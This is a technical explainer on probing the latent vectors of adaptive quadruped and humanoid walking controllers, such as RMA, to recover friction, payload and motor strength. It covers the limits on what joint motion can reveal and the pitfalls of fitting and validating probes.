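# Decoding terrain, friction and body parameters from the latents of adaptive walking controllers

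## How a walking robot infers what it cannot sense

Adaptive walking controllers are neural networks that drive the joints of a legged robot and adjust its gait to conditions the robot has no sensor for, such as the grip of the floor or the weight on its back. They usually learn in simulation. One part of the network compresses the last fraction of a second of joint and body motion into a short vector of numbers, called the *latent*, which the rest of the network uses to compute the next movement. Decoding the latent means finding out whether friction or payload can be recovered from it, how accurately, and whether the gait depends on that information.

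A 12 kg quadruped with three motors in each leg and no camera might carry a sandbag on its back from concrete onto an oily plastic sheet. Its sensors are *proprioceptive*, meaning they measure only its own joints, body attitude and motion. A camera would add little here. Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, point out that cameras and lidar cannot reliably measure friction or how much the ground gives, and that vegetation, snow and water interfere with them.

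A single reading from the proprioceptive sensors is not enough to determine what the legs should do next. The network in such a robot typically outputs a target angle for each joint, and a PD (proportional-derivative) controller, which works much like a damped spring, turns the gap between target and actual angle into torque. The joints sag further below their targets under a heavier load, but also when the motors are weak. A motor that delivers 90% of its nominal torque needs a gap about 11% wider to hold up the same weight, and a healthy motor needs that same gap to hold up 11% more weight. Friction is even harder to infer because, until a foot slides, the joint angles and the tilt of the body can be identical on oil and on dry concrete, even though the foot can safely push much harder on the concrete.

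A series of readings can often reveal hidden conditions that a single reading cannot. *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) relies on the fact that a joint's movement differs from what the controller commanded, and that the difference depends on these conditions. Half a second of commands and responses can therefore contain information about load and grip that is missing from any single frame.

### Teachers, students and probes

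In simulation, a program can read quantities that the deployed robot cannot measure. These are called *privileged information*. Developers randomize them for each simulated robot and patch of ground so that training covers many combinations, a practice called *domain randomization*. Used alone, it produces one gait for all conditions, which Kumar and colleagues argue sacrifices performance for robustness and is too cautious.

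The usual solution uses two networks. The *teacher* receives the privileged information as an input and can adapt its gait to it. The *student*, which runs on the real robot, learns to imitate the teacher from sensor history alone. The teacher computes the latent from the privileged information, and the student learns to reproduce it from the history using a network called the *history encoder*. This resembles *system identification*, the engineering task of estimating physical parameters from a system's inputs and outputs, but it is implicit because the student never outputs an explicit friction coefficient or mass.

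To read a physical quantity from the frozen network's internal activity, an analyst has to add a *probe*, a small model fitted to predict that quantity. The usual score is R², the share of the quantity's variance that the prediction explains. A score of 1 is exact, 0 is no better than always guessing the mean, and a negative score is worse than that. The data limit how well any probe of a student can do. If two values of a parameter lead to the same motion, they cannot be distinguished from that motion, and the parameter is not *identifiable* from it.

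### Rapid Motor Adaptation, step by step

The standard design is Rapid Motor Adaptation (RMA), which Kumar and colleagues built for the A1, a fairly cheap quadruped from the Chinese firm Unitree. Training has two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, the simulator supplies a vector eₜ of 17 environment values at each time step t: three for the added mass and its position on the robot, twelve for the strength of each motor, one for the friction coefficient, and one for the local terrain height. To get the terrain value, Kumar and colleagues round the height under each foot to one decimal place and keep only the largest of the four, so that the controller does not come to depend on fast, accurate measurements of the ground. The teacher therefore never receives the outline of a step, so its latent is a poor place to probe for one.

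An encoder network μ compresses the 17 values into 8, which Kumar and colleagues call the *extrinsics*. The base policy π then takes 30 sensor values (12 joint positions, 12 joint velocities, roll, pitch and four on/off foot contacts), the previous action and the extrinsics, and outputs 12 target joint angles:

zₜ = μ(eₜ)

aₜ = π(xₜ, aₜ₋₁, zₜ)

Kumar and colleagues train μ and π jointly by reinforcement learning, which adjusts networks by trial and error to raise a reward. Nobody prescribes what the eight numbers should mean, so μ learns whatever encoding helps raise that reward. The reward grows with forward speed up to 0.35 m/s and shrinks with sideways drift, mechanical work, hard foot impacts, foot slip, jerky torque and several other faults. They use a common algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), for 15,000 iterations, or 1.2 billion simulated steps, which takes about a day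 on a desktop computer with one graphics card.

The real robot has no eₜ, so the second phase trains a substitute for the encoder. This is the history encoder φ (the "adaptation module" in RMA). It takes the states and actions of the last 50 steps, which is half a second, and outputs an estimate of the extrinsics:

ẑₜ = φ(xₜ₋₅₀, …, xₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₅₀, …, aₜ₋₁)

L = ‖ẑₜ − zₜ‖²

The loss L is the squared distance between the student's latent and the teacher's. The simulator provides both the history and the correct latent, so this is ordinary supervised learning. Inside φ, a small network first reduces each time step to 32 numbers, three convolution layers then pick out patterns across time, and a linear layer produces the eight outputs. The choice of loss matters for decoding because, under squared error, the best possible output for a given history is the average of all the teacher latents compatible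 with that history. If half a second of motion fits both a heavy load and weak motors, the ideal student outputs a latent between the teacher's latents for those two cases.

Kumar and colleagues let the student's estimate ẑₜ drive the base policy while they collect training histories, starting when φ is still random. They label each history with the correct zₜ, update φ and repeat. Such data, generated by the controller under training, are called *on-policy*. If the teacher's latent steered the robot instead, the histories would show only smooth, competent walking, and φ would not be trained on the stumbles that its own errors cause. The second phase takes 1,000 iterations, 80 million steps and about three hours.

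On the robot, the two networks run at different speeds, with no shared clock. The history encoder updates the latent about 10 times a second, and the base policy computes joint targets 100 times a second from the most recent latent. Kumar and colleagues argue that this works because the hidden conditions change more slowly than the state of the legs. They also tried a simpler design, a single policy that takes the whole history as input. It produced unnatural gaits, performed poorly in simulation, and could run only 10 times a second on the on-board computer.

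The ranges from which Kumar and colleagues drew the simulated conditions are these:

| Parameter | Training range | Test range | Input to the teacher's encoder? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.05 to 4.5 | 0.04 to 6.0 | Yes |
| Payload (kg) | 0 to 6 | 0 to 7 | Yes |
| Centre of mass (printed as cm) | −0.15 to 0.15 | −0.18 to 0.18 | Yes |
| Motor strength (1 = nominal) | 0.90 to 1.10 | 0.88 to 1.22 | Yes |
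| PD position gain Kp | 50 to 60 | 45 to 65 | No |
| PD damping gain Kd | 0.4 to 0.8 | 0.3 to 0.9 | No |
| Chance of a fresh draw, per step | 0.004 | 0.01 | – |

The centimetre unit for the centre of mass is almost certainly a mistake, since 0.15 cm is only 1.5 mm. *Dynamics Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion via Intrinsic Dynamics Head* (Arora and Ratha, 2026) uses the same numbers in metres.

The two PD gains in this table vary from robot to robot, but they are not among the 17 values, so the teacher's latent cannot contain them. They change how the joints respond, and the student may well encode a stiff gain as a light load. The friction range extends far above 1.0, the figure Kumar and colleagues give for rubber on concrete, so a large part of it covers surfaces with more grip than a robot will ordinarily walk on.

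The test ranges extend only slightly beyond the training ranges, so they are a mild case of *distribution shift*, where test conditions differ from those seen in training. If the draws are uniform, six in seven test payloads still fall inside the training range, so a good average score is weak evidence of how well the controller handles heavier loads.

Conditions also change during a walk (last row), on average every 2.5 seconds in training and every second in testing. At the test rate, about 40% of the half-second histories include a change, so in those the current friction value is the wrong label for part of the motion.

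### Other ways to train the latent

Lee and colleagues had published a teacher and student the year before RMA, for the ANYmal quadruped, and their student imitates the teacher's actions as well as its latent. With a bar over the teacher's quantities, the loss is

L = (āₜ − aₜ)² + (l̄ₜ − lₜ)²

The teacher's privileged information here consists of 71 values, mostly about the ground. They include the heights of nine points around each foot, the slope under each foot, contact states and forces, friction at each foot, and any external force on the body, but not payload mass. The latent has 64 numbers, and the student reconstructs it from up to 100 steps, or two seconds, of history, again using data the student itself generates. When Lee and colleagues dropped the latent term and trained the student on actions alone, it did about as well on slopes and under sideways pushes but failed more often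 on steps. Memory length also made little difference on even slopes but a large difference on steps, where the hind legs have to clear an edge that the front legs struck a moment earlier. So the action term alone can produce a decent walker, but a developer who wants the student's latent to match the teacher's has to train for that explicitly.

Researchers still use this recipe. Arora and Ratha train the baseline for their Unitree Go2 quadruped with a privileged encoder like RMA's, a 100-step history encoder and Lee and colleagues' two-part loss. They keep the policy frozen while training the history encoder, and they use RMA's friction range of 0.05 to 4.5. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) propose a rival method in *CARO* and train an RMA baseline with a latent of 32 numbers and 25 steps of history. There seems to be no standard latent size, so a result about a latent of eight numbers may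 not hold for one of 32 or 64.

A second family drops the teacher. In Nahrendra, Yu and Myung (2023), in *DreamWaQ*, the policy learns alongside an estimator, in a single stage. The estimator takes a short history and produces an explicit estimate of the body's velocity together with a latent, and a decoder has to reconstruct the next sensor reading from the estimator's output. *SF-TIM* (2024), a jumping controller for quadrupeds, takes over this estimator, and so does *CMoE* (2026), a humanoid controller, which gives the loss in full:

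L = ‖ṽₜ − vₜ‖² + ‖õₜ₊₁ − oₜ₊₁‖² + β·KL

The first term is the error in body velocity, and the second is the error in the predicted next reading. The third, a Kullback–Leibler divergence with weight β, keeps the distribution of latents close to a simple fixed one. During training, a separate value network (the critic) estimates future reward to guide the policy's updates, and only the critic receives privileged information. *PIE* (2024), which describes a parkour controller, credits this arrangement, called the *asymmetric actor-critic*, with reducing two stages of training to one. The critic is used only in simulation. According to Nanowerk (2023), the real DreamWaQ robot runs just the estimator and the policy, each in under a millisecond.

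No term in that loss mentions friction or payload. If a probe finds friction in such a latent, it is most likely there because it helped predict the next sensor reading. There is also no teacher's latent to compare with, so one of the main checks possible with RMA is unavailable. New controllers still use this approach. *PUMA* (2026), a vision-based parkour controller for quadrupeds, trains in one stage and has a recurrent estimator that outputs body velocity, footholds and a 64-number environment latent.

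Some recent designs train the teacher and student at the same time. *Beyond Domain Randomization* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this on a two-legged robot, with a loss that pulls the student's latent toward the teacher's without changing the teacher's. *RAIWAY* (Nam, Lee and colleagues, 2026), whose robot is a biped on large wheels, adds a second term that moves the teacher's latent toward what the student can predict, with a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over training. A close match in RMA shows that the history contained the information the teacher encoded, because the teacher is fixed before the student is trained. But in RAIWAY, the two latents can also match because the teacher stopped encoding what the student could not recover.

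Recurrent policies can do without a separate latent altogether. A recurrent network, such as the gated recurrent unit (GRU), carries a vector of memory from one step to the next and updates it with every reading. Whatever the network has picked up about load or grip sits in this hidden state, mixed with the rhythm of the gait, the body's speed and anything else that proved useful. The hidden state then plays the part of the latent, and a probe has more to disentangle. (A GRU does not by itself imply this design: Lee and colleagues also tested a GRU student, but trained it to match the teacher's latent.)

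Nam and colleagues offer a rare direct comparison. Their simplest baseline has a privileged critic and the same architecture as the full controller, including the GRU, but no explicit estimator or contact latent. It climbed a 16 cm step cleanly in 5 of 20 trials, while the full controller did so in all 20. The result comes from one unusual robot and one step, but it suggests that a recurrent memory trained on reward alone can miss information that a dedicated latent would have supplied.

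### Two readings of the latent

The latent can be read as a compressed estimate of physical parameters. Dai and colleagues describe RMA's latent as "a proxy for system identification", and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their method resembles system identification. They also report that the extrinsics shift when the robot steps onto an oiled sheet, as an estimate of friction should.

The other reading is that the latent encodes how behaviour should change. Kumar and colleagues lean towards this reading when they explain why the method works. They write that they do not "need this vector of extrinsics to be correct in some 'ground truth' sense", as long as it leads to the right action. Elsewhere they state that the extrinsics encode only the correction needed for the environment. Their benchmark fits this view because a version trained to output the 17 values themselves did worse than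 RMA.

Comparing the latents from floors with friction coefficients of 2 and 4 can help show whether the encoder estimates parameters or encodes behaviour. A robot that walks at 0.35 m/s is unlikely to slip on either floor, so the same gait suits both and the reward does not push the encoder to distinguish them. A parameter estimate should still differ between the floors, while a behaviour code may be the same. A behaviour code may also be the same for weak motors and a heavy sandbag, if both need the same correction. A friction probe scored over the whole range from 0.05 to 4.5 could therefore have a poor R² even when the latent is adequate on oil, where the gait has to change.

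A high R² shows that friction can be decoded from the latent, but the policy may not use it to move the legs. The teacher's encoder computes its eight numbers from the 17 values, and the reward does not penalise it for passing on more information than the policy needs. Testing whether the policy uses the information requires altering the latent while the robot walks and checking whether the gait changes.

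## What joint and body motion can reveal about friction, load and terrain

The student computes its latent from sensor history alone, so it is useful to work out the best score that history allows before fitting a probe. For some controllers, a friction R² of 0.15 is close to the physical limit and doesn't mean the network failed.

Let θ be the parameter and h the history. The spread that remains among the values of θ that fit the same h, averaged over all histories in the test data, sets the ceiling:

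R²max = 1 − E[Var(θ | h)] / Var(θ)

The denominator is the spread of θ in the test data, so the ceiling depends on the test conditions as well as the robot. The ceiling applies only to students, because a teacher's encoder receives θ directly and a probe of its latent can score higher.

### Friction: only a lower bound until a foot slips

Under Coulomb's law, the ground can hold a foot against a sideways force of at most μ times the force that presses the foot down, where μ is the friction coefficient. With fₜ for the sideways (tangential) force and fₙ for the pressing (normal) force:

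foot holds: μ ≥ fₜ / fₙ

foot slides: μ = fₜ / fₙ

If a gait never needs a ratio of tangential to normal force above 0.3, the robot moves the same way on μ = 0.6 and μ = 1.2. An hour of such walking shows only that μ is at least 0.3. The highest ratio in the history sets this bound, so a hard stop, a sharp turn or a slope can raise it (standing still on a 20° slope takes 0.36). *Contact Surface Estimation via Haptic Perception* (2020) applies the same logic to a robot that probes a surface with one foot. The robot starts with a high friction estimate and lowers it only when the foot slips.

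The bound limits R². Suppose that friction is uniformly distributed over the test range and that a decoder identifies every value below 0.3 exactly, because the robot slips there. Above 0.3, its best guess is the midpoint of the remaining range. The highest possible R² is then 1 minus the cube of the fraction of the range above 0.3. For RMA's training range of 0.05 to 4.5, that fraction is 94% and the highest possible R² is 0.16. For a range of 0 to 1, they are 70% and 0.66. This difference arises even with the same robot, gait and sensors, so friction R² scores from papers with different ranges are not comparable.

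In *Identifying Terrain Physical Parameters from Vision*, Chen, Frey and colleagues (2024) trained a stand-alone recurrent decoder for the ANYmal quadruped to estimate friction under each foot from 50 steps of history, with simulated friction between 0 and 1. When the true friction was 0.95, the decoder estimated about 0.6. They attribute this to the robot moving very similarly at any friction from 0.6 to 1.0 when no foot slips. Over five hours of simulated walking, the average error was 0.15, compared with 0.21 for the friction decoder of an earlier ANYmal controller. If friction is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 and the gait needs 0.3 to avoid slipping, even an ideal decoder would have an average error of about 0.12, so a better network could improve the estimates only slightly.

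Chen and colleagues also measured the ambiguity on the real robot, using a method anyone with a simulator can copy. They cut recorded walks into 400 ms snippets, replayed each in simulation with ten friction values from 0.0 to 0.9, and compared joint positions, body orientation and how far the feet slid. The 18 snippets with slip on a wet whiteboard matched only friction values up to 0.2, while the 220 snippets without slip on ordinary floor matched every value from 0.3 to 0.9. The values that fit a snippet about equally well give a direct estimate of the spread in the ceiling formula. So far the replay works only on flat, rigid ground, and in longer snippets the simulation drifts away from the recorded motion.

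Better sensors would reveal more about friction. Robot hands with tactile sensors can detect the first signs of slip at the contact surface and use them to estimate friction. Legged robots usually lack such sensors. *Floor Friction Assessment from Robot Tire-Surface Interaction* (2026) notes that these robots infer slip when their motion contradicts the assumption that a planted foot stays still.

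Ground stiffness is easier to estimate than friction because a foot sinks into soft ground at every step, whether or not it slips. Chen and colleagues' decoder estimated stiffness across its whole range of 1 to 10 with an average error of 0.46. But it also received height samples of the ground around each foot and used them mainly to estimate stiffness, so a blind robot may do worse. The stiffness and friction estimates both lagged by about 0.4 seconds after a foot entered new ground, since the foot has to press on a surface before the motion changes. In one simulated walk onto a slippery patch, the friction estimate for the hind foot dropped more than a second after the one for the front foot. A blind robot has information only about ground it has already stepped on, and a student with half a second of history may no longer have that information.

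### Load and motor strength: two causes, one symptom

When a robot stands still, its joints sag below their targets in proportion to total load divided by motor strength. A 12 kg robot carrying a 6 kg payload with motors at strength 1.0 has a ratio of 18 / 1.0 = 18. The same robot carrying 4.2 kg with motors at strength 0.9 has a ratio of 16.2 / 0.9 = 18, so no decoder can distinguish the two cases from sag alone.

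This limits a strength probe far more than a payload probe. If parameters are drawn uniformly from RMA's training ranges, all motors share one strength value, and the decoder reads the sag perfectly, the ceiling is about 0.81 for payload and 0.25 for strength. Payload changes the total load by up to half, from 12 to 18 kg, while strength varies by 10% either way, so most of the variation in sag comes from payload. In RMA, each motor has its own strength value, and one weak motor is easier to detect than a weakness shared by all of them because its joint sags more than its neighbours.

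Bouncing on four legs does not help. If F is the upward force the legs would produce at nominal strength, s the actual strength and M the total mass, the body accelerates at sF/M − g. Strength and mass still appear only as a ratio. These movements do separate them:

- Swinging a leg through the air. The leg's acceleration depends on motor strength and the leg's own inertia, and hardly at all on what the trunk carries. Every stride includes such a swing, so an ordinary walking history already holds some of this information.
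- Repeating a movement with a known extra weight. An added k kilograms raises the ratio by k/s, which gives s. *The Dynamic Model of the UR10 Robot and its ROS2 Integration* (2025) uses this idea on an industrial arm, running trajectories with and without a payload to find the gains of the motor drives.

Motion data can fail to separate some parameters of a robot that has no free leg to swing, such as a quadrotor. *Data-Driven System Identification of Quadrotors Subject to Motor Delays* (2024) finds that flight data determine only the ratio between the quadrotor's inertia about its vertical axis and the torque constant of its rotors.

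The motion of a leg that touches nothing can also leave motor parameters ambiguous. *Around the World* (2026) fits a motor model for a 270 g quadruped by moving each joint of a single leg with its foot in the air. The fit cut the error in predicted joint angle from about 0.49 to 0.03 radians. But once the commanded effort reached the motor's limit, a change in stiffness could be offset by a change in armature (the rotor's inertia as it acts on the joint), and the fit was stable only when stiffness was constrained to a narrow range.

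RMA has a similar problem. If motor strength simply scales the torque from the PD controller, the motion of a swinging leg reveals the product of strength and the position gain Kp, which also varies from robot to robot. A strength of 0.9 with a gain of 60 and a strength of 1.08 with a gain of 50 both give 54. Even with a perfect measurement of the leg's motion, the R² for estimating a motor's strength would then be a little over 0.5.

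Kumar and colleagues note that some parameters can "covary with identical effects on observables", and they treat this as a reason to use a small latent, which need not distinguish such parameters. The argument is fair for control, but it limits decoding, because the student can match the teacher's latent closely while the payload in kilograms remains uncertain.

Some ambiguities remain no matter how the robot moves. *A Geometric Characterization of Observability in Inertial Parameter Identification* (2017) describes masses that one could assign to either of two connected bodies without changing the robot's dynamics.

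The Fisher information matrix gives a general test for all such cases. Sobanbabu, He and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Based System Identification with Active Exploration for Legged Robot Sim2Real Learning*, approximate it as

F ≈ (1/σ²) Σₜ (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ

where f predicts the next state from the current state and action, θ now stands for all the unknown parameters together, and σ is the noise level. The Cramér–Rao bound states that no unbiased estimator can have a covariance smaller than F⁻¹. A parameter that does not affect the next state contributes nothing to F. If two parameters have proportional effects throughout the data, F has no inverse, and the data cannot fix their individual values however long the recording.

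Sobanbabu and colleagues used this to choose commands for a Unitree Go2 with a 4.7 kg payload, searching for the sequence that would best identify its mass, inertia and motor parameters. The search favoured higher speeds and high-torque gaits such as pronking, in which all four feet leave the ground together. In predicting the body's position on a separate run, a model fitted to ordinary data had 87% of the nominal model's error, while one fitted to data from the chosen commands had 67%. In a task of tracking roll and pitch commands, the figures were 96% and 73%. The researchers suspect that the model from ordinary data barely helped in this task because the ordinary movements had hardly excited the parameters that matter for attitude. These scores measure prediction and control, so they are indirect evidence that the estimated masses were correct.

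### Why an ideal student underestimates extremes

The student's training adds an effect of its own. For a given history h, let z be the teacher's latent and ẑ the student's output. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(ẑ − z)² | h] = (ẑ − E[z | h])² + Var(z | h)

The student cannot affect the second part. The first part is zero when ẑ = E[z | h]. This is the *posterior mean*, the average of z over all the conditions that fit the history, weighted by how likely each one is. If the latent has several numbers, the same argument applies to each.

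To see the effect in numbers, suppose that one latent number simply equals friction, and that friction is normally distributed in training with mean m and standard deviation τ = 0.3. Each slip event gives a noisy reading with standard deviation σ = 0.6. After n independent events with average reading ȳ, the posterior mean is

ẑ = m + w(ȳ − m), with w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

The remaining variance is (1 − w)τ², so w is also the upper bound on R². The table uses m = 0.8 and a true floor friction of 0.2.

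| Slip events | Weight w, also the ceiling on R² | Average estimate when the truth is 0.2 | R² of the raw average ȳ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.68 | −3 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.75 |

After one slip, the ideal student still estimates a very slippery floor's friction as close to average. In a plot of estimates against true values, the points follow a line with slope w, so a slope below 1 is not a sign of bad training. Stretching the estimates until the slope is 1 restores the raw average, which is less accurate (last column). The Cramér–Rao bound applies to the raw average because it is unbiased. The shrunken estimate is somewhat biased but has a smaller squared error.

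The same pull affects estimates of payloads heavier than any in training. Training the teacher to keep its latent predictable can bring the two latents closer, but it does not by itself add information to the history.

This is more complicated with real latents because the student averages latents rather than friction values. If the encoder maps friction to latents nonlinearly, the average of the latents for μ = 0.1 and μ = 1.0 may equal the latent for μ = 0.3. A probe fitted to the teacher would then output 0.3 for a history that fits either very low or high friction, but not 0.3.

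### Movements that raise the ceiling

All these limits on what motion can reveal assume a fixed way of walking. Good walking tends to reveal less about friction because it involves less foot slip, and friction can be measured only when a foot slips. RMA's reward, for instance, penalises slip.

In *Learning to See Physical Properties with Active Sensing Motor Policies*, Margolis, Fu and colleagues (2023) trained an estimator to predict friction and ground roughness from the sensor history of a simulated Unitree Go1 quadruped, using the simulator's true values as labels. A policy that received the estimates walked better than one that did not, but its friction estimates were less accurate. The paper's explanation is that the estimator can distinguish two floors only if the robot slips differently on them, and a policy that adapts well slips less on both.

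Their remedy, the Active Sensing Motor Policy, puts the estimation error into the policy's reward. In the usual passive arrangement, the error trains only the estimator, and the policy has no incentive to move in a more informative way. In the active one, the policy loses reward in proportion to the squared estimation error. (The formula in their main text would reward larger errors as printed, but their list of reward terms has the sign right.) The policy learned to drag one foot along the ground or to swipe it vigorously. The losses below are relative to the passive estimator:

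| Estimation error in the policy's reward | None (passive) | Friction only | Roughness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friction loss | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.99 | 0.49 |
| Roughness loss | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Torque penalty | −0.34 | −0.87 | −0.84 | −1.18 |

The friction estimation loss falls by half, but the torques are much higher. Each movement also helps estimate only its own target. Swiping a foot does not improve the roughness estimate, and the gait that reveals roughness does not change the friction loss.

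On real ground, Margolis and colleagues compared both estimators with a reference friction value, measured by dragging a weight made of the robot's foot material across each surface.

| Surface | Measured friction | Active estimate | Passive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 1.45 | 1.92 | 2.58 |
| Pavement | 0.89 | 1.35 | 2.42 |
| Gravel | 0.74 | 0.90 | 1.75 |
| Dirt | 0.63 | 0.90 | 2.12 |

The active estimates are off by 0.34 on average and the passive ones by 1.29, but most of the passive error is a constant overestimate. With each estimator's average offset removed, the errors are about 0.13 and 0.22, so the active estimator's advantage in ranking surfaces is smaller than it appears from the raw errors. The active estimates are also too high, enough that their R² over these four surfaces would be negative (about −0.3). Margolis and colleagues attribute the mismatch to differences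 between simulation and reality, which more informative movements cannot remove.

In *Environment Probing Interaction Policies*, Zhou, Pinto and Gupta (2019) trained a separate policy that moves for ten steps before the task begins in order to measure the environment. A network compresses those steps into an embedding, and the probing policy earns reward when the embedding improves predictions of what the environment will do next. In simulation, a one-legged hopper with eight unknown parameters scored 1,303 with this method, compared with 1,143 for a policy that used its recent history and 1,474 for one that received the true parameters. Part of the benefit came from resetting the hopper after the probing steps. Without the reset, it scored 1,193, with a large spread between runs.

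Unlike the active sensing policy, this probing policy is not given parameter labels, so it need not separate a heavy load from weak motors if both lead to the same next state. Zhou and colleagues also report that explicit estimation becomes much harder as the number of unknowns grows. A conventional identification network for the hopper had a mean squared error of about 0.00001 with two varying parameters and about 0.01 with eight.

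A robot can learn about friction from accidental slips instead of dragging its feet on purpose. *Online Friction Coefficient Identification for Legged Robots on Slippery Terrain* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) does this on the KAIST HOUND quadruped, which has a model-based controller and no latent. The method predicts the robot's motion over the last half second from a guessed friction coefficient, compares the prediction with the actual motion, and uses the gradient of the error to improve the guess.

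That gradient can be zero for two reasons. If the foot holds, the contact force does not depend on μ, and there is nothing to learn. But the gradient also vanishes when the real foot slides and the guess is so high that the model predicts a firm grip. In this second case the data do contain the answer. The exact contact model requires

v · (μ²fₙ² − fₜ²) = 0

where v is the foot's sliding speed, so either the foot is still or the friction force is at its limit. Kim and colleagues replace the zero with a small constant, 0.05, when they compute the gradient. The force then varies slightly with μ even when the model predicts a firm grip, and the guess can start to move. On slippery boards with a measured friction of 0.19, the smoothed method found a low value from starting guesses all the way from 0.05 to 1.0, while the exact gradient often stayed stuck when the guess started high.

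The smoothing doesn't help when a foot isn't slipping, so the method ignores such data. It updates the estimate only when the average sliding speed passes a threshold, about 0.29 m/s with the settings used, and it discards readings from just after touchdown, when a foot moves fast on any surface. After half a second without enough slip, the estimate returns to a default of 0.8. On the non-slippery floor it therefore stayed near 0.8, although the measured friction there was 1.0. Without slip data, a learned student outputs a value close to its training average, but nothing marks that value as a default. An analyst can account for this by scoring histories with and without slip separately.

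## How to fit and check a decoder

Fitting a probe takes seconds on an ordinary computer. Most of the work lies in collecting the right data and running the right comparisons, because a few common shortcuts can produce a high friction score from a latent that contains no friction at all. The procedure has six steps:

1. Freeze the controller's weights and let it walk in simulation in closed loop, so that the student's own latent drives the policy, as on the real robot.
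2. At every control step, record the latent, the sensor readings, the action and the true parameters, along with the identity of the simulated robot, its speed command, its foot contacts and the terrain level.
3. Choose the quantities to decode and the layers to decode them from.
4. Fit a ridge regression on some of the robots, then a small neural network on the same ones.
5. Score both on robots and environments that played no part in the fitting.
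6. Report R² for each parameter separately, and repeat everything for controllers trained from different random seeds.

If the teacher's latent drives the robot during logging, the student's score can rise or fall. The walks are smoother, which may make the student's latent cleaner, but they also contain fewer slips. Switching off simulated sensor noise usually raises the score above what it would be on the real robot. Keeping friction, payload and motor strength fixed throughout each walk is simplest, because changing them midway, as in RMA's training, mislabels some windows and lowers the score.

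The raw parameters are not always the best targets. If a gait never needs a force ratio above 0.3, friction capped at 0.3 is worth adding as a second target. The ratio between load and motor strength is also worth adding. A high R² for capped friction and a low one for raw friction would mean that the student has learned about as much about friction as it can from motion. Angles such as gait phase are poor targets in raw form because 359° and 1° are only 2° apart. *Information bottleneck for learning the phase space of dynamics* (2026) trains its probes to predict the cosine and sine of an angle, then recovers the angle from those.

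In RMA, the natural layer to probe is the student's eight-number output. Probing later layers shows whether the information is still present closer to the joint commands. For this reason, *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fits separate probes to three successive layers of a humanoid controller.

### Ridge regression, then a small network

Ridge regression predicts the parameter as a weighted sum of the latent's numbers and penalises large weights:

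(w, b) = argmin Σᵢ (yᵢ − w·zᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖²

Here zᵢ is the latent in window i, yᵢ the true parameter, w the weights, b a constant and λ the strength of the penalty. If Z holds the latents as rows, and both Z and y have had their means subtracted, the solution is

w = (ZᵀZ + λI)⁻¹ Zᵀy

The constant b is not penalized, so a very large λ makes the probe predict the mean. Each latent number should first be scaled to unit variance, using only the fitting data. Otherwise the penalty falls hardest on numbers with a small scale. λ can be chosen by cross-validation, as in *UniLAP* (2026), a study of robot-arm controllers, but all the windows from one robot have to be in the same fold. Splitting the windows at random favours too small a penalty, which lowers the score on new robots.

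A linear probe is the right starting point because the policy's next layer also begins with weighted sums, so anything the probe can decode is directly available to the policy. A network with one small hidden layer can then decode nonlinear encodings. For example, if friction lies along an arc in the latent space, ridge regression will predict it poorly and the network will predict it well. If both fail, the latents may still contain the information. *Excess Separability* (2026) describes a negative probe result as weak evidence of absence, since it covers only one type of probe at one layer.

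The score on the test robots is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)²

where ŷᵢ is the prediction and ȳ the test-set mean. Some papers report the fraction on the right instead, under the name normalised mean squared error. *GDLAM* (2026) does so, and there 1 is the score for guessing the mean and 0 is perfect. Correlation is more lenient than R² because it ignores a constant offset or a wrong scale. Estimates that are always 0.5 too high can have a correlation of 1 and a negative R², so it is useful to print both.

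A single R² averaged over all parameters gives little information. Suppose a probe of RMA's latent reaches an R² of 0.2 for each of the twelve motor strengths and 0.8 for each of the other five values. The plain average is 0.38, but the average weighted by variance in raw units is about 0.8, because payload and friction vary over much wider numerical ranges than motor strength. *UniLAP* averages its channels equally, while Pan and colleagues weight by variance.

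The ± after a score can also mean different things. *UniLAP* gives the standard deviation over five held-out splits, which shows how much the score depends on the choice of test data. This standard deviation does not show whether a second controller, trained the same way from another random seed, would encode friction equally well. To find out, the analyst has to train several controllers, as Chamachot (2026) does for a humanoid in *Evaluating Factor-Wise Auxiliary Dynamics Supervision for Latent Structure and Robustness*.

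### Two hundred robots give 200 friction values

Suppose that 200 simulated robots each provide 1,000 windows of walking and that each robot keeps one friction value throughout. The data contain 200,000 windows but only 200 independent friction values. A random 80/20 split of the windows puts about 800 windows from every robot in the fitting set and 200 in the test set. The probe can then score well even if the latent contains no information about friction, as long as the latent differs from robot to robot, for instance because it encodes payload and motor strength. The probe learns to identify each robot from its latents and returns that robot's friction, so this error always makes the latent seem to encode friction better than it does.

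The effect grows with the number of dimensions in the latent, d. If friction is unrelated to the latent and each robot's latent stays nearly constant while it walks, a linear probe explains on average d/199 of the variance in friction across 200 robots by chance. When windows are split at random, this chance fit appears in the test score. The table compares test scores from a random split with those from fitting on 160 robots and testing on the other 40, for ordinary least squares and normally distributed latents.

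| Numbers in the latent | Expected R², windows split at random | Expected R², robots split |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.04 | −0.06 |
| 32 | 0.16 | −0.26 |
| 64 | 0.32 | −0.69 |
| 128 | 0.64 | −4.3 |

The true score is 0 in every row. A well-chosen ridge penalty would bring the right-hand column close to 0 but would not correct the left-hand one. A linear probe on the 256 memory units of Pan and colleagues' controller could match all 200 values exactly. Real latents vary with the gait, which makes robots harder to tell apart and lowers the left-hand figures somewhat, but a nonlinear probe may be able to separate 200 robots with only eight numbers.

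Leaving gaps between windows does not solve this, because two clips from the same robot have the same friction however far apart they are. It is still sensible to cut the recordings into clips that do not overlap, as *LD4WAM* (2026) does with robot-arm recordings, since consecutive windows in RMA share 49 of their 50 time steps.

Error bars also have to be based on the number of robots. With 40 test robots and an R² near 0.65, the standard error is roughly 0.09 if each robot's estimates barely vary between windows. A formula that treats the 40,000 test windows as independent would give 0.003. Resampling whole robots with replacement and recomputing R² each time gives an interval that accounts for the dependence between windows from the same robot.

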